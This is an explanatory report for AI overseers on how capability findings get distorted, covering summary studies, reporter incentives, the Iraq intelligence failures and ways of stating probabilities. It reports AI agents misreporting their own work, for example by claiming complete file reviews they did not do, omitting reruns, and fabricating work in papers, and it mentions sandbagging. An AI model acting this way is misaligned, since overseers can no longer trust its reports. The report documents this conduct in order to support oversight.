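Summaries by DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and LLaMA 3.3 overgeneralised in 26% to 73% of cases, depending on the model and the instructions. Summaries by the Claude models did not differ significantly from the originals. Telling the models to avoid inaccuracies roughly doubled the odds of an overly broad conclusion overall, although it seemed to help Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The measure is strict. It counts a change from "did not" to "does not" in a sentence about coffee and heartbeats as an overgeneralisation, though this change would mislead few readers.

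Peters and Chin-Yee also provide the best evidence here on how trained people summarise. Medical experts had summarised 100 of the same articles for a digest that other experts read. Their summaries contained broad conclusions about as often as the articles did, with any difference within the margin of error. The odds of a broad conclusion were nearly five times as high in the AI summaries as in the experts'. So people can condense a finding without broadening it, at least when they and their readers both know the field, which is not the case when a generalist official writes for a minister.

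Those models date from early 2025 or before. Belem and colleagues tested whether some newer models keep the source's degree of certainty when they rewrite a sentence. The models rewrote 397 scientific findings in the style of a newspaper and paraphrased 800 sentences from radiology reports. Another AI model judged whether each new version sounded more or less certain than the original. People often disagree about such comparisons, but the AI judge matched the consensus of 129 human raters better than the average rater did. The table shows the largest models tested from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

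| Model | News style: more certain | News style: less certain | Radiology: more certain | Radiology: less certain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 15% | 31% | 16% | 3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 32% | 24% | 17% | 10% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 50% | 20% | 16% | 3% |

Models usually strengthened claims more often than they weakened them, but GPT-5.4 weakened them more often when it wrote news, so an overseer can't correct for AI summaries by assuming every claim is overstated. As a rough comparison, human-written news stories about the same findings changed the certainty in 24% of cases, about half GPT-5.4's rate.

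Rewriting single sentences is a harsher test than summarising a document. When smaller models worked on whole academic abstracts, they changed the certainty of 15% to 25% of claims, usually making them sound more certain. In full radiology reports, they changed the certainty of 2% to 5%. Nobody has yet checked these document-level results against human judgement as thoroughly as the single-sentence results.

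Repeated rewriting can add to the distortion. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, raised the certainty of 20% of radiology sentences on the first pass and 40% after five passes. With scientific findings, most of the change came on the first pass. Telling models to preserve meaning, add nothing and keep the original certainty reduced the share of distorted news rewrites from 64% to 42%. Errors toward more and less certainty became roughly equal, so the average bias nearly vanished, but many individual claims were still wrong.

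The newest models, such as Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, might do better, but these experiments did not include them. Size alone did not prevent distortion, since GPT-5.4 distorted news when rewriting it about as often as the smallest model in its family did.

AI models have become much better at finding errors. Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott (2026), in *Verifying the Verifiers*, tested how many errors in policy research papers AI checkers could detect. The share rose from about 30% with the first reasoning models to 99% with the best model in July 2026. That doesn't show how well they would notice a missing caveat in a briefing, but comparing a briefing with its source takes little effort. *Cross-Lingual LLM-Judge Transfer via Evaluation Decomposition* (2026) includes six ready-made questions on certainty, such as whether a summary leaves out hedges like "may" or "suggests" and whether it turns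 a preliminary finding into an established fact. An official can give a model the source, the briefing and these questions, then look up each passage it flags.

### When an AI agent writes the first report

AI agents can now run experiments and write up the results, so a finding may be distorted before any person retells it. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Epoch AI's Owen and Bye (2026) asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human-developed one they had never seen. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain, after the researchers excluded rule-breaking improvements and adjusted for slower training. Claude Fable 5 achieved no real gain.

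Both models reported more than that. They had repeated nearly identical training runs, which made a good score by chance more likely. If a useless method has an even chance of beating the old one in any single run, at least one of five independent runs will beat it about 97% of the time (1 − 0.5⁵ ≈ 0.97). Fable 5's write-up mentioned the reruns only in passing, and Sol's left them out. Both models also overstated how original their methods were. Owen and Bye found little in the write-ups that was directly untrue, and were unsure whether the models were cheating or confused. A reader would have needed the experiment logs to find the problem.

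Agents also misreport simpler work. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on reviewing sets of files small enough for them to read in full. In 67.9% of the 1,140 runs, the agent did not open every file. In 53% of those incomplete reviews, the agent falsely claimed to have covered everything, and in another 28% it did not mention the gap. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed planted defects about 1.8 times as often as agents that had opened every file. An official who has an agent read a developer's evaluation files should therefore check the agent's log to see which files it opened.

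The problem is worse in longer reports. Nine agents in *Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) each wrote 15 scientific papers, and 114 of the 135 failed an integrity check. The most common faults included claims of work the agents had never done and numbers that contradicted their own records. GPT-6 Astra did best, with 11 of its 15 papers passing, but it was also the judge.

Lee and colleagues call the 114 papers "not honest", which goes further than their test. *Beyond fabrication* (2026), a companion study, explains that a paper had to satisfy every checklist item that counted, so one mismatch between the text and the code could fail it. An overseer who reads that 84% of AI-written papers are dishonest is reading an overstatement that began with the researchers who ran the test.

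### A checklist for reading a secondhand report

Many of these distortions overstate AI capability when the original finding was a success and understate it when the finding was a failure. "The model failed our test" can become "AI cannot do this" just as easily as "the model passed" becomes "AI can". Accurate reports may also show some of the signs below, so the signs are reasons to check the source rather than proof of distortion.

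| Distortion | Sign in the report | Effect on the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Omitted condition | No model version, date, set-up or limit on computing; no mention of defenders | Inflates if the condition made the test easier; mutes if it held the score down |
| Rounding | A round number with no unit or sample size, or "all", "none" or "most" in place of a count | Either |
| Widened scope | A present-tense sentence about "AI" or "models" in general, with no task named | Inflates a success; mutes a failure |
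| Possibility stated as fact | "Shows", "proves" or "will", with no "may" or "suggests" anywhere | Inflates |
| Added doubt | Hedges on every sentence, including plain counts such as "3 of 10" | Mutes |
| Test result stated as real-world ability | "Can" or "cannot" followed by a real target, such as a bank, with no mention of a simulation | Inflates a success; mutes a failure |
| Finding turned into advice | "Should", with nobody named as making the recommendation | Inflates |
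| One-sided selection | Only warnings or only reassurances, although the test had mixed results | Follows the writer's own view |
| Best run reported alone | A top score with no number of attempts | Inflates |
| Ungraded runs counted as failures | A success rate with no statement of how many runs the testers graded | Mutes |
| False claim of a complete review | "All files reviewed", with no list or log of the files opened | Either, depending on what the reviewer missed |

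## Judging the reporter: interests, pressure and shared sources

Unlike the volunteers in the retelling experiments, most people who brief a board or a minister about AI have a stake in what they report, and they work inside organisations that limit what evidence they see. An overseer who can't check a capability claim can still learn quite a lot about the person making it.

### How doubts disappear inside an organisation

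In *Organizations* (1958), James March and Herbert Simon described "uncertainty absorption", in which people draw inferences from evidence and then pass on the inferences without the evidence. A testing team might tell its manager that a model took over an undefended network in 3 of 10 attempts. The manager tells the risk officer that the model can take over small networks, and the risk officer writes "cyber risk: high" in the board paper. Each step could be reasonable, but a director who reads "high" can't tell how many attempts it rests on or whether the testers would have chosen that word.

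Boards can't avoid relying on other people's inferences from logs, because directors don't have time to read the logs themselves. This gives a lot of influence to whoever draws the inferences. People further along the reporting chain can hardly check them, so they have to go by how much they trust that person.

*Communicating Uncertainty*, in Issues in Science and Technology, describes experts who deliberately leave out their uncertainty because they feel that spelling it out would suggest more precision than they have. The decision maker then has to guess how strong the evidence is, and may guess wrong.

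People also dislike passing on bad news. Rosen and Tesser named this the MUM effect in 1970, for "keeping Mum about Undesirable Messages". Dibble (2017), in *It's More Than Self-Presentation*, asked American students to imagine glimpsing a close friend's exam score before the friend asked them about it. On a seven-point scale, their reluctance to share the score averaged 5.44 if the friend had failed and 2.27 if the friend had passed. It made no difference whether the friend asked in person, by text or by email. Fear of upsetting the friend predicted reluctance much better than fear of blame did.

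An imagined exam is very different from a ministerial briefing, but an older experiment found a similar effect in real behaviour between strangers. *Reluctance to transmit bad news when the recipient is unknown* (1979) describes how researchers "lost" postcards on public transport in five European cities. When the message was important, finders forwarded more of the cards with good news than of those with bad news, except in Madrid.

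Whether an AI finding is bad news depends on who hears it. A chief executive who has announced a launch date won't want to hear that the model has a dangerous capability. The head of a new safety agency may be less pleased to hear that a model is harmless. An overseer should therefore consider which findings their own staff expect them to welcome.

### Why interested advisers give vague answers

An adviser may also deliberately slant a message, and a listener who expects this will discount it. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Sobel and Crawford, 1982) works out how much information can still get through. *Cheap Talk* (Dean, 2017) presents a simple mathematical version, which can be recast for AI.

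Suppose a model's danger is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 100. Only the developer knows the number. The regulator wants the strictness of its rules to match the danger, while the developer wants rules that are 10 points looser. Each is less happy the further the rules are from what it wants.

The regulator can't trust an exact figure. If it believed whatever number it heard, a developer whose model's true figure was 60 would report 50 to get the rules it preferred. The regulator would expect this and add 10, the developer would then subtract 20, and soon the regulator could learn nothing from the reported numbers.

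A choice between two words, "low" and "high", can still work. Say the developer switches from "low" to "high" at danger level *c*. The regulator sets its rules at the midpoint of the range each word covers, which is *c*/2 for "low" (0 to *c*) and (*c* + 100)/2 for "high" (*c* to 100). The developer will be honest on both sides of *c* only if these two settings are equally far from *c* − 10, the setting it wants when the danger level is *c*. So *c* − 10 must equal their midpoint, *c*/2 + 25, which gives *c* = 70.

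The regulator will then set its rules at 35 if the developer reports "low" and at 85 if it reports "high". A developer whose model stands at 75 would like the rules set at 65. An honest "high" makes them 20 points stricter than it wants, and a false "low" makes them 30 points looser than it wants. The developer therefore tells the truth, because the only lie available would leave the rules further from 65.

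As the two sides' interests move apart, fewer messages can work:

| How much looser the developer wants the rules | Most messages that can work | Danger levels at which the message changes |
|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 5 | 36, 64, 84 and 96 |
| 5 points | 3 | 53 and 87 |
| 10 points | 2 | 70 |
| 25 points or more | 1 | None, so the message carries no information |

The ranges are also uneven. With a 10-point gap, "low" covers everything from 0 to 70, while "high" covers only 70 to 100. A warning from someone who wants loose rules is therefore more informative than reassurance from the same person. When a campaigner wants stricter rules than the regulator does, an admission that a model is fairly safe is more informative than an alarm.

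The model assumes that sending a message takes no effort and carries no penalty, that nobody can check messages, and that the regulator knows how far apart the two sides' interests are. Even then, communication isn't guaranteed, because there is always another outcome in which the adviser talks at random and the regulator ignores it. Real reports can be more informative than this. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts this kind of cheap talk with models in which an adviser can withhold facts but can't lie about them. A developer's report under California's law falls in between, since the law forbids materially false statements but lets developers redact.

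A regulator benefits directly from gathering its own evidence, but *Cheap Talk With Two-Sided Private Information* (Moreno de Barreda, 2010) shows that doing so can also make an adviser's messages less informative. An agency that starts its own tests should not assume that developers' unverifiable summaries will stay as useful.

### What each reporter has to gain

Most people in an AI reporting chain could gain something by overstating or understating a system's capabilities. The table lists plausible incentives, though a person who has one may well resist it.

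| Reporter | Possible gain from overstating | Possible gain from understating |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Investment, customers and prestige | Lighter rules and an earlier release |
| Evaluator who depends on a developer for access | Attention, and demand for more tests | Early access to the next model |
| Official | Budget and priority for their unit; cover if something goes wrong | Agreement with a policy the minister has already announced |
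| Advocate of strict rules | Public attention, donations and new laws | Credibility with cautious listeners |
| Sceptic | A weak, exaggerated version of the claim to knock down | A name for good judgement among people tired of hype |

Advocates have been unusually open about their methods. In *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, leticiagarcia (2025) described working as a policy adviser for ControlAI, which campaigns for regulation of the most powerful AI systems. Between late 2024 and mid-May 2025, the adviser briefed more than 70 British parliamentarians, of whom 80% to 85% were only somewhat familiar with AI. One in three then publicly backed a campaign that calls AI an extinction risk.

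The adviser found that opening with the claim that AI could wipe out humanity worked badly, because listeners asked how. Showing them a 2023 statement on extinction risk and letting them read the signatures worked better. The signatories included Nobel laureates, AI scientists and the heads of the leading companies, and a nonexpert can reasonably take notice of those names. But a parliamentarian persuaded this way still knows little about why the signatories are worried. The adviser also warned that too much technical detail could be counterproductive, and recommended memorable lines such as "AI is grown, not built".

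To ControlAI's credit, the account tells campaigners to be honest and say what they believe. Several parliamentarians and their staff said that technology firms often lobbied them about AI's benefits, so the briefings gave them a side they had heard less about. The one-in-three figure is ControlAI's own, and it measures how persuasive the briefings were, which may have little to do with how accurate they were.

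Some parliamentarians suspected that company heads were exaggerating the danger to attract investors. The adviser answered that Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, had left Google to speak about the risks, and that some employees had been willing to give up millions of dollars in shares to do the same. This is a good answer to the charge of hype, since people rarely give up that much money to say something they don't believe. But they could be sincere and still be wrong about the danger.

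A company's board can only stop what it knows about, though another parliamentarian thought it would stop any system that posed unacceptable risks, saying "That is what boards are for!" When OpenAI's directors removed chief executive Sam Altman in November 2023, they said he had not been "consistently candid" with them. Helen Toner, one of those directors, said on a podcast in May 2024 that the board had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter and that Altman had repeatedly given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes.

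Toner's account comes from one side of a bitter dispute. Bret Taylor, who had since become board chair, replied that an outside review had found the removal was not caused by concerns about product safety. His reply addresses why the directors acted, but not whether they had been getting accurate information. Any board that hears about safety only through its chief executive has the same weakness, even if the chief executive is honest.

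### Iraq's weapons and a single informant

Intelligence on Iraq before the 2003 war is one of the best-documented cases of officials passing on claims without mentioning the doubts about them. In October 2002, American intelligence agencies jointly judged in a National Intelligence Estimate that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence concluded in its *Report on the U.S. Intelligence Community's Prewar Intelligence Assessments on Iraq* (2004) that most of the estimate's major judgements overstated the underlying evidence or were not supported by it.

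The agencies' belief that Iraq had mobile biological weapons plants came mostly from one Iraqi defector, code-named Curveball. A foreign intelligence service questioned Curveball and refused an American request for direct access, so analysts in the United States worked from 112 written reports. Interpreters translated Curveball's English and Arabic into another European language, and American officers translated that back into English. The repeated translation caused some misunderstandings.

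Analysts at the CIA, the Defense Intelligence Agency and the State Department all told the committee that Curveball had supplied most of the detail. The three agencies' apparent agreement came largely from this one man. He was a *common source*, meaning a single test or informant behind several reports that look independent.

The estimate cited "multiple" sources for the mobile plants. But one source other than Curveball had described laboratories for research, with no mention of production, and another had provided a single report, which contained inconsistencies. Satellite analysts found buildings where Curveball had said the plants were, and colleagues took this as confirmation, although the images showed no plants. A State Department analyst said that without Curveball, the remaining evidence would have been that Iraq had a motive for a mobile programme and was trying to buy parts that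 would support one.

Several people had doubts about Curveball. The only American intelligence official to meet him before the war, an adviser on loan from the Defense Department, noticed that he had a terrible hangover. The adviser later learned that the foreign service was still trying to find out whether Curveball was who he said he was. The adviser emailed these worries to a CIA manager on February 4, 2003, the day before Secretary of State Colin Powell presented the case against Iraq at the United Nations. The CIA had not shared its concerns with all the analysts at other agencies who used the reports. Curveball told The Guardian in 2011 that he had made the story up.

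The committee also found a problem it called "layering" in the claims about chemical weapons. Analysts thought that a particular type of tanker truck might be a sign of chemical or biological weapons activity. They inferred from the trucks that Iraq might be moving chemical weapons, and concluded from this that it had restarted production and had a stockpile of up to 500 tonnes. Uncertainty absorption happened at each step, so a reader of the estimate saw the conclusion about production but could not know that it depended so heavily on the trucks.

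Space limits also weakened the summary. The full text gave even odds that smallpox was part of Iraq's weapons programme, "although credible evidence is limited". The writers left those words out of the summary, partly for lack of room, and expected people to read both. Americans were debating whether to vaccinate people against smallpox at the time, and an analyst told the committee that anyone who read only the summary would "absolutely" have been misled.

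Dissent also failed to reach senior officials. Agencies had argued since spring 2001 about whether Iraq wanted certain aluminium tubes for nuclear work or rockets. The Director of Central Intelligence, the president's main intelligence adviser, told the committee that he didn't know about the dispute until September 2002. The CIA had tested the tubes without inviting the Energy Department's nuclear experts. A CIA analyst explained, "We were trying to prove some things that we wanted to prove."

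### What the public versions left out

The American public saw an unclassified paper that was firmer than the estimate. The Los Angeles Times' *Key Revisions Were Made to CIA Document* reports that the public version repeatedly omitted qualifying language and dissenting views. According to a press report republished by Global Policy Forum, it dropped "We assess that" from the claim that "Baghdad has begun renewed production" of several chemical agents, and left out an admission that the agencies had "little specific information" on Iraq's chemical stockpile.

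Something similar happened in Britain, where the government published its dossier on Iraq's weapons on September 24, 2002. The dossier drew on work by the Joint Intelligence Committee (JIC), which assesses intelligence for ministers. In a September 9 draft, the JIC had admitted, "We have little intelligence" on how Iraq planned to use chemical and biological weapons. Salon (2004) reported that the published dossier instead had a much softer passage about how intelligence rarely gives a complete account.

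Lord Butler led the official inquiry, which published the *Review of Intelligence on Weapons of Mass Destruction* (Committee of Privy Counsellors, 2004). Butler called the missing warnings a "serious weakness", according to RFE/RL (2004), and criticised the prominent claim that Iraq could deploy some weapons within 45 minutes. According to a summary from the Acronym Institute, he found that politicians had not deliberately distorted the intelligence and that the dossier went to its "outer limits" but not beyond.

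The Independent reported that Butler also thought it a mistake to publish the dossier under the JIC's name, because this led people to rely on the intelligence more than it justified. AISI's name could likewise lead people to rely too heavily on a minister's letter that leaves out AISI's conditions. The later Iraq Inquiry agreed with Butler that the government should have seen the risk of combining an assessment of evidence with a case for action. In *Iraq WMD assessments, July to September 2002*, a chapter of that inquiry's report, former JIC chair Sir John Scarlett said that the front page of every JIC assessment since the Butler Review has carried a box on the strengths and weaknesses of the intelligence behind it.

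People still dispute whether politicians pressed analysts for particular answers. The Senate committee found no evidence that they did. The Carnegie Endowment (2004) criticised that finding on the day the report came out, calling the report "less than half the story". Prados, in *PR Push for Iraq War Preceded Intelligence Findings*, later pointed to a July 2002 draft of the American public paper, written before Congress had asked for the estimate the paper supposedly summarised. The draft is strong evidence that officials were preparing the public case before the formal assessment existed, but weaker evidence that anyone made analysts change their classified judgements. The committee's account of shared assumptions could explain most of the errors without such pressure.

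### Where the comparison with AI fails

AI overseers have a big advantage over the people who relied on Curveball, because testers can run a model again. AISI tested Mythos repeatedly and published the conditions, so a company director who doubted the ministers' letter could look up the test. The advantage shrinks when a developer keeps a model or the findings about it private, as with the encryption warnings of December 2026, which a later section covers.

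The errors in the Iraq case mostly overstated the threat, so an overseer who learned only from that case would discount every warning. AI reports can also understate capabilities, as AISI's first post on Mythos probably did because it covered an early version of the model.

Negative results also need different handling. American analysts explained the lack of evidence for Iraqi weapons by assuming that Iraq was hiding them. AI testers have better grounds for suspecting that a low score understates a model's abilities, since weak elicitation or sandbagging (deliberate underperformance) can lower scores, but they can investigate by trying harder to elicit the capability or by examining the transcripts. A reporter who treats high scores as proof of danger and low scores as proof of concealment is repeating the analysts' mistake, because no result could change their mind.

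### Goldman's five kinds of evidence

When two experts disagree, a nonexpert usually can't settle the question directly. In *Experts*, the philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001) proposed five kinds of evidence that could help: the two experts' arguments, agreement from other experts, other experts' ratings of the two, their interests, and their track records.

A listener who can't judge every technical step in an argument may still notice that one expert keeps answering objections while the other never does. This test works fairly well for AI reports because some of the most important objections are simple. Anyone can ask whether the simulated network had defenders and can tell whether they got an answer. But Goldman warns that quick, smooth replies may only show good coaching. The ControlAI adviser, for example, recommends that campaigners practice regularly and suggests keeping about 80% of a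 pitch the same while experimenting with the rest. So an overseer should give credit for answers to the objection and very little for fluency.

Several experts who agree may add no more evidence than one. Goldman imagines a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru believes. Their agreement adds nothing, even if the guru is usually right. More generally, a second expert's agreement adds nothing if they would be just as likely to agree with the first when the claim is false as when it is true. (A later section works through the arithmetic.) Several British accounts of Mythos add nothing to AISI's findings for this reason, since the ministers, Ofcom and the trade press were all relaying AISI's work. METR's results on software tasks are better support for a fast doubling time because they come from different tests. An expert who has looked for mistakes in AISI's method and found none also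 adds some evidence, even without running a new test.

Ratings by other experts include prizes and degrees, but these are currently a poor guide to who can judge AI capabilities, because testing models is too new a field to have settled qualifications. Hinton's Nobel Prize is strong evidence of expertise in neural networks, but much weaker evidence that he can judge whether a model could break into a bank's computer systems. It would probably help more to ask two rival testing teams what they think of the team that did the work.

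A reporter's interests are often the easiest thing for a nonexpert to discover. Goldman cites a review of studies of new cancer drugs, in which 38% of nonprofit-funded studies reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those funded by drug companies. Some of that gap may reflect which drugs companies chose to study. In AI, comparing interests seldom settles which of two conflicting reporters to believe, because nearly everyone close to the leading models has some stake in them. Goldman adds that a whole field can share a bias, for example by overselling its findings to outsiders to win funding. Interests are more useful for deciding which statements to check first, starting with those that suit the speaker.

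Goldman thought that track records might be the best evidence. A novice can check many of an expert's answers once enough time has passed. Only an astronomer can predict an eclipse a century ahead, but anyone can see whether it happens on the day. Claims about AI capabilities can often be checked within months, as AISI's April judgement of Mythos could. A correct answer counts for more when there were many ways to be wrong, so "this model will finish the second range by June" is a better test of a forecaster than "models will improve". Track records are of little help in judging predictions of human extinction, and they have to be written down, which few advisers do.

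*No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, a 2024 paper, argues that philosophers should give up this project, and expresses doubt that novices can reliably reach better-justified judgements in this way. Goldman's own conclusion was mixed, and a juror who has to choose between two unfamiliar witnesses may be unable to tell which to believe. Overseers are in a better position because they can ask for more evidence, commission a check and come back to the same adviser next year. They can therefore use Goldman's tests to decide what to check as well as whom to believe.

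### Questions to ask about a reporter

An overseer can put most of these questions to the reporter directly, and the rest to someone who knows the reporter's work.

- Did you see the test results yourself, or someone's summary of them? Whose?
- If we ignored that one test or informant, what evidence would be left?
- Have the other people who agree with you examined the evidence separately, or did they hear it from the same place?
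- Who disagrees, and may I speak to them without you in the room?
- What do you or your organisation gain if I believe this, and what would you lose if I didn't?
- Do you need the developer's goodwill for access, funding or your next job?
- Which answer do you think I was hoping for?
- Are you telling me what the evidence shows, or making the case for a decision?
- What result would have led you to the opposite conclusion?
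- Which of your earlier claims can we now check, and how many were right?

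## Reading likelihood words, percentages and error bars

A reporter who has read the test results and has nothing to gain can still mislead an overseer, because people attach very different odds to words such as "likely". In March 1951, American intelligence agencies wrote that an attack on Yugoslavia that year "should be considered a serious possibility". Sherman Kent, a CIA official, was on the board that had worked on the text. In *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964), he recalled that the head of the State Department's planning staff asked him a few days later what odds the phrase stood for. Kent said about 65% in favour of an attack, which startled the planner, who had assumed a much lower figure. Kent then asked the other board members what odds they had meant, and their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

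Kent drew up a five-step scale on which "probable" meant 75%, give or take about 12 points. He wanted writers to use "possible" only when they could not estimate the odds, and never to add words like "serious" or "distinct" to it. Some colleagues laughed, and Kent gave up trying to get the agencies to agree on a fixed vocabulary. His rule about "possible" is still useful to anyone reading about AI, because a claim like "It is possible that this model could help an attacker" gives no odds and is true of almost any model.

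Several organisations now have official scales that match likelihood words to percentages. American intelligence analysts use the scale in ICD 203, the directive on analytic standards, and their British counterparts use the probability yardstick. The IPCC, the United Nations' panel on climate science, has its own scale.

| US: ICD 203 | UK: probability yardstick | IPCC | NATO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance, 1–5% | Remote chance, 0–5% | Exceptionally unlikely, 0–1% | |
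| Very unlikely, 5–20% | Highly unlikely, 10–20% | Very unlikely, 0–10% | Highly unlikely, under 10% |
| Unlikely, 20–45% | Unlikely, 25–35% | Unlikely, 0–33% | Unlikely, 10–40% |
| Roughly even chance, 45–55% | Realistic possibility, 40–50% | About as likely as not, 33–66% | Even chance, 40–60% |
| Likely, 55–80% | Likely or probable, 55–75% | Likely, 66–100% | Likely, 60–90% |
| Very likely, 80–95% | Highly likely, 80–90% | Very likely, 90–100% | Highly likely, over 90% |
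| Almost certain, 95–99% | Almost certain, 95–100% | Virtually certain, 99–100% | |

The same word can mean different probabilities on different scales. The IPCC, whose ranges overlap on purpose, counts a 90% chance as "likely", but American and British reports use "likely" only for lower chances. In an American report, "unlikely" can mean a chance as high as 45%. A minister who reads that a model is "unlikely" to give useful help with a weapon may feel reassured, although the writer thought the odds were nearly even. The California and New York laws and the EU Code don't require AI developers to use any of these scales, so an overseer should ask what percentage the writer meant.

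### Which format readers understand best

An official scale helps little if readers don't look at it. *Facilitating sender-receiver agreement in communicated probabilities* (Mandel and Irwin, 2021) describes a 2009 test of the IPCC scale by David Budescu and colleagues. Budescu's team showed people sentences from IPCC reports and asked for their lowest, highest and best estimates of the probability the authors meant. One group saw only the words, another could also consult a table of the official ranges, and a third saw the range right beside the word. The third group's answers came closest to the official meanings. Later studies, including one in 24 countries and 17 languages, found the same.

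*Verbal probabilities* (Wintle, Fraser and colleagues, 2019) reports a similar experiment on the American scale with 924 members of the public, about half of them Australian. Each participant read eight sentences from real intelligence reports, such as one predicting that the situation in Afghanistan would "very likely" get worse. Wintle and colleagues also tried a pop-up that showed the range when readers moved the mouse over the likelihood word.

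Mandel and Irwin tested the NATO scale on 1,202 people in the United States and Canada, and added a percentages-only format. Participants saw the full scale first, except for some of the words-only group. Everyone then read an invented forecast about whether half of 1,000 displaced civilians would survive. For some participants, it said "likely", "likely" with "60% - 90%" beside it, or only the percentages. The others got the equivalent versions for "unlikely".

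The table shows how often readers' best estimates fell inside the official range. The Budescu figures come from one of the later studies, which Wintle and colleagues summarise.

| Study | Words only | Words, with the scale available separately | Words with the range beside them | Range only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Budescu and colleagues, IPCC scale | 21% | 19% | 30% | |
| Wintle and colleagues, US scale | 59% | 64% | 82% | |
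| Mandel and Irwin, NATO scale | | 40% | 69% | 69% |

Numbers on the page, with or without words, worked best in every study. A separate table hardly helped, partly because people rarely used it. In Wintle's experiment, only 47% of those given a link to the scale clicked on it, and those who did checked it for about two of the eight sentences. The pop-up did no better than the table.

Wintle and colleagues also compared readers' full ranges with the official ones. If a reader takes "very unlikely" to mean 1–15% and the official range is 5–20%, the two ranges share 10 of the 19 percentage points they cover together, an overlap of 53%. The average overlap was 32% when readers saw only the words and 66% when the official range appeared beside the word.

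Some of this improvement comes from readers repeating the "60% - 90%" they have just seen. The numbers still help, because without them many readers in Mandel and Irwin's experiment couldn't tell the "likely" forecast from the "unlikely" one, and the median estimate was about 50% for both. Among readers who saw only words, 37% gave a best estimate within a percentage point of 50%, compared with 6% of those who saw only numbers. Even when they saw numbers, about three in ten readers gave a best estimate outside the stated range.

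Words for low probabilities caused the most disagreement in Wintle's experiment, where estimates for "unlikely" and "very unlikely" varied much more than those for "likely" and "very likely". This is a problem for reports about AI because many of the most serious claims concern things that probably won't happen. Budescu's team found that people's interpretations of IPCC phrases varied with their politics and their beliefs about climate change, so directors who already think AI is overhyped may well take "likely" to mean a lower probability than their colleagues do.

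According to Mandel and Irwin, several studies have found that people prefer to give probabilities in words but receive them in numbers. One suggested reason for giving them in words is that words are harder to prove wrong. An overseer who insists on a percentage beside every likelihood word will therefore meet some resistance, including from people who are comfortable with numbers.

### Likelihood and confidence

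A probability means little without some idea of the evidence behind it. *Analytic confidence* is a rating of how good the evidence for a judgement is, stated separately from the probability that the judgement is true.

An adviser might judge it likely, at 70%, that GPT-6.2 Astra could sometimes break into a network while a security team was fighting back, since the model solved AISI's hardest cyber range in all 12 attempts. But no security team was responding in that test, so the evidence is indirect and weak, and the adviser should report low confidence alongside the 70%.

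Now suppose that testers send a model the same kind of request 2,000 times and get a dangerous answer 20 times. The next such request is unlikely to produce a dangerous answer (the probability is about 1%), and the adviser can have high confidence in that figure because it comes from 2,000 trials.

A single test with defenders present could move the 70% to 95% or to 20%, so it would be worth running one before an expensive decision. Another 2,000 requests would barely move the 1%, so the overseer can go straight to asking whether 1% is tolerable. It may not be if users send a million such requests a day.

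People easily confuse likelihood with confidence. "We have low confidence that the model can do this" might mean that it probably can't, or that nobody has looked properly. For this reason, ICD 203 tells analysts not to put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence. But when the two are separated, one can get left out, as when the summary of the American estimate on Iraq kept the odds on smallpox but omitted the warning about thin evidence.

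### Numbers and false precision

Many experts object that a percentage looks more exact than their knowledge is. One of Kent's colleagues accused him of giving language "a bogus precision". When Alan Barnes asked the analysts he managed in a Canadian intelligence unit to write phrases like "very unlikely (1/10)", they feared that readers would think the figures were calculated scientifically. Wintle and colleagues report that the analysts got used to the numbers over the eight-year trial, and that the numbers drew closer attention to the judgements.

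*The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2018) found that rounding forecasts into a few broad categories, including the seven on the American scale, consistently made them less accurate. If the fine detail in experts' percentages were noise, as the objection implies, rounding would not have reduced accuracy. The study used 888,328 forecasts from a tournament on world politics, and the loss of accuracy was not confined to extreme probabilities or to events in the near future.

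The difference between 58% and 78% can be informative, though both are "likely" on the American scale. It may also matter to a regulator who would order new safeguards at 70% but not at 60%. An adviser who thinks 70% is too exact can give a range such as 60–80%, which is still much clearer than a word like "likely".

The tournament is much less informative about rare events. Suppose one adviser puts the chance of a certain kind of AI accident at 1% a year and another puts it at 0.1%. If the accident would kill thousands, this tenfold difference matters a great deal. But 100 separate forecasts of this kind would pass without an accident about 37% of the time if the first adviser is right (0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37) and about 90% of the time if the second is. An overseer would need hundreds of comparable cases to tell which adviser is right.

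Novel events are even harder to forecast. Forecasters in the tournament could often look up how similar elections or conflicts had gone, and they soon learned whether they had been right. Nobody has a record of forecasting what happens after AI systems take over most AI research. Numbers for such an event can still show how far two advisers disagree, but the study gives no reason to think their second digit is meaningful.

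### How much ten attempts can show

Testers' results need the same care as experts' opinions. In AISI's first test of Mythos, the model took over a simulated network in 3 of 10 attempts. Ten attempts are too few to estimate its true success rate precisely, so the rate could be well above or below 30%. If the true rate were 7%, the model would still succeed three or more times in about one of every 40 such tests. If the true rate were 65%, it would succeed three or fewer times about as often. The range from 7% to 65% is the exact 95% interval. Intervals calculated this way contain the true rate at least 95% of the time.

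| Successes | Observed rate | Exact 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 10 | 0% | 0–31% |
| 3 of 10 | 30% | 7–65% |
| 6 of 10 | 60% | 26–88% |
| 12 of 12 | 100% | 74–100% |
| 30 of 100 | 30% | 21–40% |
| 300 of 1,000 | 30% | 27–33% |

Overseers most need to remember the first row. A model that failed every time in only ten attempts could still have a true success rate of nearly a third, so the result is less conclusive than it sounds.

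The newer checkpoint of Mythos took over the same network in 6 of 10 attempts, compared with 3 of 10 for the older one. The intervals for the two checkpoints overlap a good deal. If the checkpoints were equally able and had nine successes between them in 20 attempts, the newer one would lead by three or more about 18% of the time. The doubled score is therefore some evidence of improvement, but not very strong on its own.

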